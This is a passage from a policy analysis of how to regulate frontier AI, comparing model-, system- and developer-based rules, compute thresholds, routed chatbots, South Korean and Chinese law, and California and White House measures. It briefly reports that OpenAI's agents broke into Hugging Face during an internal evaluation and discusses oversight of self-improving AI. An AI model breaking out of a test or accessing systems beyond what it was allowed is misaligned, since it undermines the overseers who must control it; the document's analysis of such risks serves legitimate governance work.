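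However, not all ability comes from the main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. At the low end, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold. The developer makes some of these improvements, but a company building a product can add others, such as tools and scaffolds. The claim is therefore strongest for a pure router, which adds no new abilities, and weakest for products whose models work together.

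Weights can also leave the company before it has a product. Anyone who steals them, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, gets the model without the router, classifiers or usage limits. A law that applies only after a product launch would come too late in both cases. Supporters of system rules could reply that the developer's own servers are also a system and bring them under the law. That would work, but a duty to guard the weights on those servers is effectively a rule about models.

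Regulating the companies that train models also gives a regulator fewer companies to watch. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at top speed. About 10,000 of these chips would have to run for a year to reach 10^26 operations. Few companies can do this, and the owner of the data centre can confirm how much computing they used without learning their methods. Thousands of companies build products on the resulting models. But the companies that train the models don't control those products. A developer that sells API access cannot inspect a customer's router or test the competitor's model behind it.

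Finally, a company can estimate training compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model or count its users. But Heim and Koessler call compute an even cruder proxy for risk than for ability. They want a threshold to determine which models a regulator looks at. It could also trigger precautions, but the company should be able to drop these if tests show they are unnecessary. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. LawAI's article also treats the threshold as a filter, and neither work claims that regulating models is enough.

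### What has changed since 2024

Better training methods have weakened the link between compute and ability. LawAI's article cites estimates that improved algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, four doublings in three years, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would need about 6 × 10^24 in late 2026, below even the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler expected this trend and gave it as a reason to lower thresholds over time. They also gave reasons to raise them, such as covered models turning out to pose little risk. McCandlish's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below 10^26 FLOP seems to strengthen the case for lowering California's threshold.

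Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. That advice is now outdated. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, so leaving it out could miss an important part of their training. SB 53 and the European Commission's guidelines both count it.

The argument that few companies train such models is also somewhat weaker now, because 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million at the chip price assumed earlier.

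The argument about timing, however, has become stronger. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, when one of the models involved was not part of any public product.

### The case for regulating the deployed system

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known statement of the opposite view. Its main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is in the attachment or on the linked page, and the attacker doesn't have to show the model either one. A developer who wanted to guarantee that a model never helped a phisher would have to make it refuse to write emails.

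Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of most misuse. Whether an answer does harm depends on how someone uses it, and an attacker can hide their purpose. Training the model to refuse therefore blocks honest work, lets attacks through, or both. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a disinformation campaign. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading posts did 50 times more than false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

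They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the purpose. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, then withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. But they still thought a blanket refusal to make nude images was justified, since it would burden users much less than a refusal to write emails. By that reasoning, blanket refusals could also make sense for a narrow set of requests about weapons, if the possible harm is great enough and few honest users need the answers.

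Anthropic made a similar tradeoff with Fable 5, which sends some harmless biology questions to a weaker model to be sure of catching dangerous ones. Anthropic did this with classifiers around the model, and Mythos 5 has the same weights with some of the safeguards lifted. The example therefore also supports the claim that the same weights can be safe in one product and dangerous in another.

A blog post, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, illustrates the claim with an extreme case, an app that can only label a picture "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", however capable the model inside it is. Few frontier products are so narrow, and the design of a general assistant that writes code and sends messages provides much less protection. Even the hot-dog app's design provides no protection if a thief can take the model out of it.

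Narayanan and Kapoor argued mainly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents. When an agent breaks out of a test by itself, no attacker is hiding a purpose from it. Some of their judgements also look less secure now. In 2024 they argued that information about making pathogens was already easy to find and that the laboratory work was the hard part. A year later OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although only as a precaution.

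More importantly, their argument doesn't count against testing models. They want red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system do harm, to give early warning of what the most advanced models make possible. They prefer outside testers because a developer that finds a danger it can't fix has to admit to releasing a dangerous product. A regulator can only get early warning if it knows about new models early. Their case is therefore strong against a law that treats a model as safe because it refused harmful requests in a test, but much weaker against one that makes developers find out what their models can do.

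In a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures belong with the model and others with the system or its use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right, but it leaves open which measures belong where.

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, goes further and recommends taking compute out of South Korea's safety rules altogether. The country's AI safety institute would instead test AI after deployment in fields where it greatly affects people, monitor failures and publish the results. Those tests would show how a router behaves with real customers, which no test of the weights can do. But they would come after release, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues more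 broadly that many policy proposals don't account for the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely.

### Internal use, open weights and a router that changes every day

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and lets only its own researchers use it for a year. SB 53 makes the company a frontier developer from the start of training and, if the company is large enough, requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. A law that covered only public products would require nothing of the company. Lawmakers would have good reason to extend such a law to systems that a company's own staff use, because an agent's tools, network access and monitoring matter as much inside the company as outside it. Internal use is therefore a strong argument against regulating only products on the market, but a weaker one against regulating systems.

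System rules are harder to apply to open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run it without filters, and no operator is responsible for private copies. A model rule gives the regulator one good opportunity to act, before publication. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. That would cover companies that run open models for customers, but not a criminal with a private server.

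How much this matters depends on what Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do. They and their colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and substantial for making intimate images without consent. This comparison is sensible before any release, but their judgment on software flaws needs updating, because Anthropic now considers Mythos 5's hacking ability strong enough to restrict the model to vetted customers.

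A router that changes every day causes trouble for both kinds of rule. Under a model rule, these changes require no new tests because the models' weights stay the same, even though harmful requests may now go to a different model. A system rule that required a full safety test of every version would be unworkable, since the operator would change the product again before the testers finished.

For a pure router, a simple calculation can replace most of the testing. Take the earlier pair of models, of which the large one refuses 99% of harmful requests and the small one 90%. If s is the share of harmful requests that the router sends to the small model, then:

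product's refusal rate = 0.99 − 0.09s

To keep the refusal rate at 95% or more, the operator must keep s below 0.04/0.09, or about 44%. It can check this every morning by sending the router 1,000 harmful test requests and recording which model each is routed to, without generating any answers. The sampling error in s would be about three percentage points, which changes the refusal rate by less than 0.3 points. If the law required only 90%, the operator would not need a daily check, because both models meet that standard and so does any mixture of them.

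The formula assumes that all harmful requests are alike. If the router mostly sends the small model the requests that model handles worst, the true refusal rate is lower than the calculated one, so testers should measure each model on the kinds of request it actually receives. A conversation that switches models partway through may also go wrong in ways that testing single requests would not reveal. The calculation does not cover products whose models work together, which should be retested as a whole after a major change.

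### South Korea: a compute threshold for "AI systems"

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 sets out safety duties for the most advanced AI, and Article 24 of the accompanying decree sets the compute threshold. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the duties apply to AI that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, uses cutting-edge technology, and is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. The company must have a process for finding and reducing risks throughout the AI's life, and must send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

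It isn't clear whether these duties apply to models or to systems. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) and Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, both from US law firms, describe the threshold as a test for AI systems. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers results such as predictions, recommendations, and decisions" with some autonomy. This definition is close to the EU's and fits a whole chatbot better than a set of weights.

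BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained about this ambiguity in August, when the ministry consulted on a draft notice explaining how to carry out Article 32. The group wants the duties to apply to models, since the threshold is based on training. It expects an official working group to consider that question and whether a compute threshold is still appropriate.

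Neither the decree, as Shin & Kim summarise it, nor the draft notice, as BSA describes it, provides for adding up the compute of separate models. The threshold refers to "cumulative" compute, but the notice explains this as "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning", which sounds like the stages of training one model. On this reading, a chatbot that routes among three models trained with 3, 4 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP is below the threshold. If the regulator treated the chatbot as one AI system and added up the compute of all three models, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

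The other two conditions would make adding up models' compute less crude in South Korea than elsewhere. Forty small models might together exceed 10^26 FLOP, but a product that merely routed among them would hardly count as cutting-edge. However, a product below the compute threshold is outside Article 32 no matter how capable it is, because it has to meet all three conditions.

A third party that runs a router would usually have no duties under Article 32. Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that these duties fall on the developer, while the company offering the service must tell people that it uses AI and label generated content. A company that substantially modifies an AI can take on the developer's duties. Examples in the ministry's non-binding guidelines include changes to the architecture and changes to the deployment environment that expand the system's use.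 A regulator could argue that putting several models behind a router makes one of these changes. But under the draft notice, the modification must bring the AI within Article 32, and a router adds almost no training compute, so the argument would work only if the regulator also added up the models' training compute.

The Korean draft notice does close a gap that California leaves open, where fine-tuning by another company takes a model from just below the threshold to just above it. The company that did the fine-tuning would have all the Article 32 duties if the model also met the other two conditions. BSA objects that this company cannot see the original training data or test results and should answer only for the risks that its own changes create. The objection is fair for duties about the original training but less convincing for tests of what the finished model can do, since the company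 can run those itself.

The timetable in the guidelines is workable for a router that changes every day, but it would need something like the daily check as well. Eichen reports that developers must update their risk assessments every quarter and send new documents within a month if a modification increases the risk. The router could go through about 90 versions between two quarterly assessments.

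Most internal use seems to fall outside the Act. Shin & Kim describe an AI developer as someone who "develops and provides" AI, and a company that keeps a model to itself doesn't provide it.

So far the Act has had little force. Fines go up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year. Only a very limited set of advanced models would meet the technical thresholds, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. In November the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was still unclear who has which duties, and that the law lacks good procedures for deciding who is responsible when an AI acts on its own and causes an accident (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The same month, the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김 (2026), in *AI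 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The government could use the amendments to settle whether Article 32 applies to models or systems.

### China: filing a service

The law firm HSF Kramer describes China's AI regulation as a mix of national plans, technical standards and separate rules for particular applications, including generative services. China has no single AI law like the EU's. The main rules for generative services, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and have no compute threshold. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

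A company can therefore have duties in China without having trained a model. A public chatbot that routes among three suppliers' models is a service, and the company that offers it is the provider. The regulator has allowed applications that only call an already filed model through an API to use a lighter registration process. It has also told public applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use. An operator adding a model overnight would need to check that the model has a filing and update the displayed name and number.

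The Measures do not mention routers, and it is unclear whether sending more requests to a different filed model would require anything new. They also mainly concern unlawful content. A service that meets their requirements could still help someone attack a power grid, and nobody would have to test whether several models could do more together than alone.

The Measures do not cover internal research or a model whose developer has published the weights but offers no public service. China could cover such cases with a separate law. Heim and Koessler note that an early draft of a general AI law listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", which would need stronger safety and security measures.

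### Which duties belong where

South Korea's guidelines for high-impact AI, meaning AI used in sensitive fields such as health care and lending, divide duties according to what each company controls. Eichen explains that the developer tests the AI in varied scenarios and builds in an emergency stop, while the company offering the service tests it in real conditions and must be able to pause it. The same principle works for routed products:

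| Duty | Company that trains a model | Company that runs the product |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Protects the weights from the start of training | Protects any copies it holds |
| Testing before deployment | Tests each model for dangerous abilities, including before internal use | Measures refusals, and tests abilities if models work together |
| Monitoring | Watches internal use and customers' API accounts | Watches each user's activity across all the models |
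| Incident reports | Reports thefts and internal incidents, and helps explain others | Reports incidents in the product and lists the models involved |
| Notice of which model answered | Gives each version a distinct name | Records the model behind each answer and tells the user |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model or cuts off API access | Stops the product or removes a model from the pool |

A company that trains its own models and runs the router has both sets of duties. An operator that uses models only through APIs has no weights to protect. But a thief could steal weights from an operator that hosts a closed model under licence as easily as from the developer, so the duty to protect them should apply to everyone who holds a copy.

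South Korea's decree lets a company that has not materially modified a high-impact AI use some of the developer's safety measures, though the company apparently has to adapt them to its own product. An operator could likewise rely on the developer's tests for a single model's abilities, but not for the abilities of a team of models that the developer never tested.

Monitoring needs the most care when a router draws on several companies' models. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it is easier to spot misuse afterwards, from the hundreds of requests an account may have made, than to judge each request as it arrives. Suppose someone makes 300 requests that look harmless one by one but together amount to planning an attack, and the router sends 100 to each of three suppliers. Each supplier may see its 100 mixed with requests from all the operator's other customers under a single account. Only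 the operator can see the whole pattern, so it should be required to look for it. To do so, it must keep records of what its users ask, which creates a privacy risk. If the person goes to the three suppliers directly, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, no single company sees all the requests.

Incident reports have a similar problem. South Korea's draft notice requires a report within 24 hours of a company becoming aware of an incident, an account of the initial response within 7 days of that report, and a full explanation within 15. BSA points out that the draft doesn't specify which company must report, and that a developer may not hear about an incident in someone else's product. The operator will usually hear first but may be unable to explain why a supplier's model behaved as it did. The operator should therefore send the first report and alert the developers, who would then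 have to help find the cause. BSA considers 15 days too short for a full explanation, and its objection is stronger when three companies have to compare logs.

EU and South Korean transparency rules require companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but not which model answered. China's display rule comes closer, although a list of the models in a product doesn't show which one produced a given answer. The router already has this information, so recording it would take little extra work. A label naming the model might help an attacker learn how to get routed to the weaker model, but the attacker could often work that out by trial and error. If regulators think the risk is serious, they could make the label optional and still require the records, which investigators need in any case.

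A shutdown order that covers only one model can make a routed product less safe. In the earlier example, the product refuses 91.8% of harmful requests when the router sends 80% of them to the small model. If a regulator withdraws the large model because of some other danger, the small model handles every request and the refusal rate falls to 90%. The order should also cover whatever replaces the withdrawn model, and stop the product if the operator hasn't tested the replacement. For a closed model, the developer can enforce the order by cutting off API access. If the weights have been published, the developer can't cut off access to the copies, so the regulator would have to send the order to every company that runs one.

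## Regulating the developer instead of the technology

Developer-based regulation applies to a company because of its size or activities, and then covers all its models and systems. If the company trains its own models, regulators do not have to decide whether its router is part of a model. But such a law usually would not cover a company that only routes among other companies' models, because that company does not develop frontier AI.

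### The Carnegie proposal

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, July 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach. It argues that a company's characteristics, not those of its models, should trigger the law, and that most of the duties should concern how the company behaves as a whole.

One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's reasons for regulating the developer is that powerful AI systems now combine several models with scaffolding. Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is alone, and a rule that applied only to the stronger model would leave the weaker one unregulated. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model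 just because each took less compute to train. Controlled tests have found that many such teams add little but some add a lot, so the law shouldn't assume either result.

Some risks don't come from a model's properties. A spy could steal a training method and use it to build an equally strong model without copying any weights. An employee could sabotage a company's safety systems, or managers could quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such sabotage. A law that only governs how developers test and release models would address none of these problems.

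Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. US law often regulates financial firms as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. A routed chatbot is more like a bank's product because its operator can change the router or the pool of models at any time.

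They also object to using dangerous abilities as the main trigger for regulation. If finding such an ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. A spending trigger avoids this problem because the company's legal status stays the same whatever its tests find.

### The proposed trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim to develop or train advanced models on broad data so that they can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. They offer it only as an illustration. Lawmakers could change the amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold.

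These choices matter a great deal. Take three imaginary companies:

- Company A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At the chip price assumed earlier, this costs about $280 million, and the company spends another $500 million on staff and experiments.
- Company B spends $3 billion on research but uses no more than 9 × 10^25 FLOP on any model.
- Company C earns $5 billion a year from a router over other companies' models and trains no advanced models itself.

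| Trigger | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion of research spending | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A model above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Either one | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Both | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The "either" rule is the best of these for finding developers, but no version covers the router company.

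Ball and Ramakrishnan would spare small companies by setting the threshold high. Start-ups would then have no duties, and regulators could concentrate on the few companies at the frontier, which by the paper's estimate number five to ten in the United States.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a working group convened by Governor Newsom published in June 2025, is more sceptical about company-level thresholds. It warns that a general measure of size, such as headcount, can miss a small company with a powerful model and cover a large one that is only experimenting with AI. The working group preferred training compute among the cost-based measures available at the time, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. It considered thresholds based on risk tests or real-world effects promising but harder to apply. Research spending is a better measure than headcount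 because it concerns AI, but it can still miss a small, efficient company.

The following month, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would become a transparency law for the largest AI companies, drawing on the group's recommendations. The final law is a hybrid. It covers companies that train a very large model and places additional duties on those with high revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of design a sensible intermediate step.

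### What changes for a developer with its own router

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a large developer would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models and systems. The reports would cover models still in training and explain the company's tests and precautions. Between reports, the company might also have to disclose any major decision likely to make its AI much more capable or add substantially to the risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

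OpenAI could not have omitted the router from such a report on the original GPT-5 by arguing that a router is not a model. The report would also have had to cover important findings about the small models and the version with extra parallel computation. How a developer divided its products into models would not change its duties.

The company would still have to decide which changes were important enough to disclose. Suppose it retrains its router and the product's refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 95% to 91.8%. The product has no new abilities, but it now answers 8.2% of harmful requests instead of 5%, an increase of 64%. Whether that is a substantial increase in risk depends on what the requests are about. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring abilities and risks would remain difficult. Their proposal only removes the separate argument about what counts as a model.

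Their paper leaves open how strict the duties should be. The options range from publishing information to the constant government inspection that nuclear plants face. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or consult independent auditors before risky decisions.

Ball proposed a different arrangement in a related paper, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, would set standards for AI developers and certify those that met them. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified developer would be protected from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its AI. The standards could cover routers and scaffolds as well as models, and a private body could probably update them faster than a legislature could. But a company that thought it had little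 to fear from lawsuits might not join.

### Where the routing question remains

Company C does not meet the sample trigger because buying access to models does not count as developing them. Training a small classifier to choose among the models would not count either, since a classifier cannot do a wide range of intellectual tasks. Training a capable language model as the orchestrator would count, but it would probably cost far less than $1 billion.

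Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier companies, or others acting for them, to build and control most of the widely used systems. If so, few people will use products like Company C's. But Sakana AI already sells one such product, Fugu. The law could cover every developer whose model Fugu draws on without giving anyone a duty to test the combination.

Lawmakers could add a second trigger for any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on access to general-purpose models. This would cover a very large router company, but also a bank that bought the same amount of access for its own staff. It would not cover a small company with an unusually good orchestrator. Testing the product itself would be a better way to find dangerous combinations.

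A spending trigger can miss a small but capable lab even if the lab trains everything itself. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, already a leading AI developer, spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023. It would have been below a $1 billion trigger unless it had more than $567 million of other research costs that year. The sample clause also counts planned spending, but that would cover such a lab only if it intended to cross the threshold in the current year.

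Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection seriously, accepting that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons. If only a few companies were developing such models, a second law could cover them. Otherwise, they admit, they have no very good answer. Restrictions on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation, so they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They also cautiously allow for an additional trigger based on clearly dangerous abilities. That would cover a small lab, but it would again give the lab a reason not to look too closely for those abilities.

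The sample clause has no exception for foreign companies, so a Chinese developer that spent $2 billion on research would meet the trigger. But if the developer published its weights and had no offices, assets or customers in the United States, a regulator could do little to make it report. An American company could download the weights and put them behind a router without becoming a frontier developer. The regulator would need a rule for that company's product, or for companies that host such models.

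Subsidiaries are easier to deal with. If a parent company divides $1.2 billion of research equally among three subsidiaries, each spends only $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators have several ways to treat related companies as one, including the common-control tests in banking law. They also expect this kind of evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

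A joint venture is harder to cover because it may have no single controlling company. Suppose two companies each spend $700 million on their own research and each pay half the cost of an $800 million joint lab. Together they spend $2.2 billion, but if the law counts only what each entity spends directly, the lab and both parents fall below the $1 billion threshold. Counting each parent's $400 million contribution to the lab brings that parent's total to $1.1 billion. The law should therefore count research that a company pays for as well as research that it carries out.

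### The Keeping Human Control of AI Act

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. Becker told reporters that the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest but did not name them, according to Focal News.

These companies would publish monthly reports on their most advanced models, showing how much computing power went to safety and how much to making AI more capable. Independent evaluators would check the reports. The bill also aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Focal News describes a cap on the share of computing power a company could use for this work, and a waiting period before it could use a new model internally to train others. California's Office of Emergency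 Services would review both limits every quarter.

The San Francisco Focal's story the next day, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), describes the limits as conditional. It says the office could act only after certain findings, for example that AI was advancing too fast for developers to keep control of it. The office could then limit frontier research, delay the internal use of new models or make companies reserve some computing power for reducing risks. A company would therefore face a permanent cap under the first account but possibly none under the second.

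A cap on the share of a company's computing power used for self-improvement would apply however many models the company had. If the cap were 20% and a company used 10^27 operations in a quarter, it could use up to 2 × 10^26 of them for self-improvement, whether on one model or forty. This is an advantage over a compute threshold for each model, which a company could avoid by dividing the work among smaller models.

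The phrase "five labs moving fastest" would need a legal definition. Lawmakers could rank companies by computing power, research spending or test results, and each ranking might produce a different five. A company's status would also depend on its competitors, since the sixth company could become subject to the rules just because the fifth slowed down. A fixed threshold would let companies plan ahead, although the number of companies above it could grow.

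The bill is at the start of the legislative process and imposes no duties yet. State Senator Jerry McNerney has introduced a separate bill to temporarily pause development of recursive self-improvement, and another that would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the proposed Assure Act would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI legislation when he takes office in January.

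### The White House accord

At the federal level, six companies have accepted commitments that apply to them by name. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later.

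The original accord had no timetable. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the White House published these dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, appointed an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for technical safety controls |
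| End of January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, convened independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says the controls are meant to stop models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. That aim would apply to the Hugging Face incident regardless of how many models took part or how much compute OpenAI had used to train them. The accord's implications for an ordinary chatbot are less clear. The team and auditor will monitor "model safety", but the published commitments do not specify whether that includes testing a router.

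The value of audits will depend heavily on the auditors' access and independence. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, compares private AI testers to the credit rating agencies that gave high grades to bad mortgage securities while being paid by the banks selling them. He would prefer testers with independent standards and long experience of how products fail, like the safety-testing company Underwriters Laboratories. He also notes that Anthropic has given researchers from METR access similar to an employee's. An auditor with such access could inspect unreleased models and the software that connects them, which outside tests of a public product would miss.

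### Objections to company-level rules

Large companies could use such rules to protect their position. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start'*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the White House accord and circulated the draft, while Nvidia's chief executive helped gather support. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where companies agreed to the accord, but did not sign it. Even if the rules exempt small companies, customers may come to expect the same audits from them. A $10 million audit would be 1% of a $1 billion research budget but 20% of a $50 million one.

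This is a good reason not to let the largest companies write the standards. It is a weaker objection to a high spending trigger, which puts the legal costs on those companies and spares their smaller competitors. A company just below the trigger might limit its research to avoid the duties, so lawmakers could phase the duties in as spending rises.

Company-level rules could also cover harmless work. A large developer may have a spam filter, a translation model and hundreds of small experiments besides its frontier models. If every one of them needed a full safety assessment, the company would waste a lot of time. Ball and Ramakrishnan's disclosure rule mostly avoids this problem because it covers major new abilities and dangerous tendencies. A cap on self-improvement would be harder to confine to risky work. Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve training software, which is ordinary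 work at an AI lab, would count as self-improvement.

Rules about how people use AI can cover even more activity that is harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in important decisions. They argue that it was worded broadly enough to cover a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. The bill exempted companies that were officially small businesses, but many ordinary employers are too large to qualify. A law that regulated AI developers would not affect those employers.

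The most serious objection is that spending is a poor measure of danger. One company can waste $1 billion on failed experiments while another trains a dangerous model cheaply. The amount counted as spending also depends on accounting choices. If a company buys $2 billion of chips for research and spreads the cost over four years, its accounts show $500 million a year, although it paid the full amount at once. The sample clause refers to money "spent" and doesn't specify which figure to use. Spending is still easier for outsiders to check than training compute, because large companies already have audited accounts.

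Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company-level trigger would need fewer updates than a model-level one, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The leading companies probably do change more slowly, but the spending threshold would still become outdated. If research became three times as productive every year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $111 million in two years, so better methods would weaken this trigger much as they weaken a compute threshold. New dangers would still be most likely to appear first at the largest companies, so the trigger would remain useful for early warning. But the government would need another way to find older dangers that had become cheap to reproduce.
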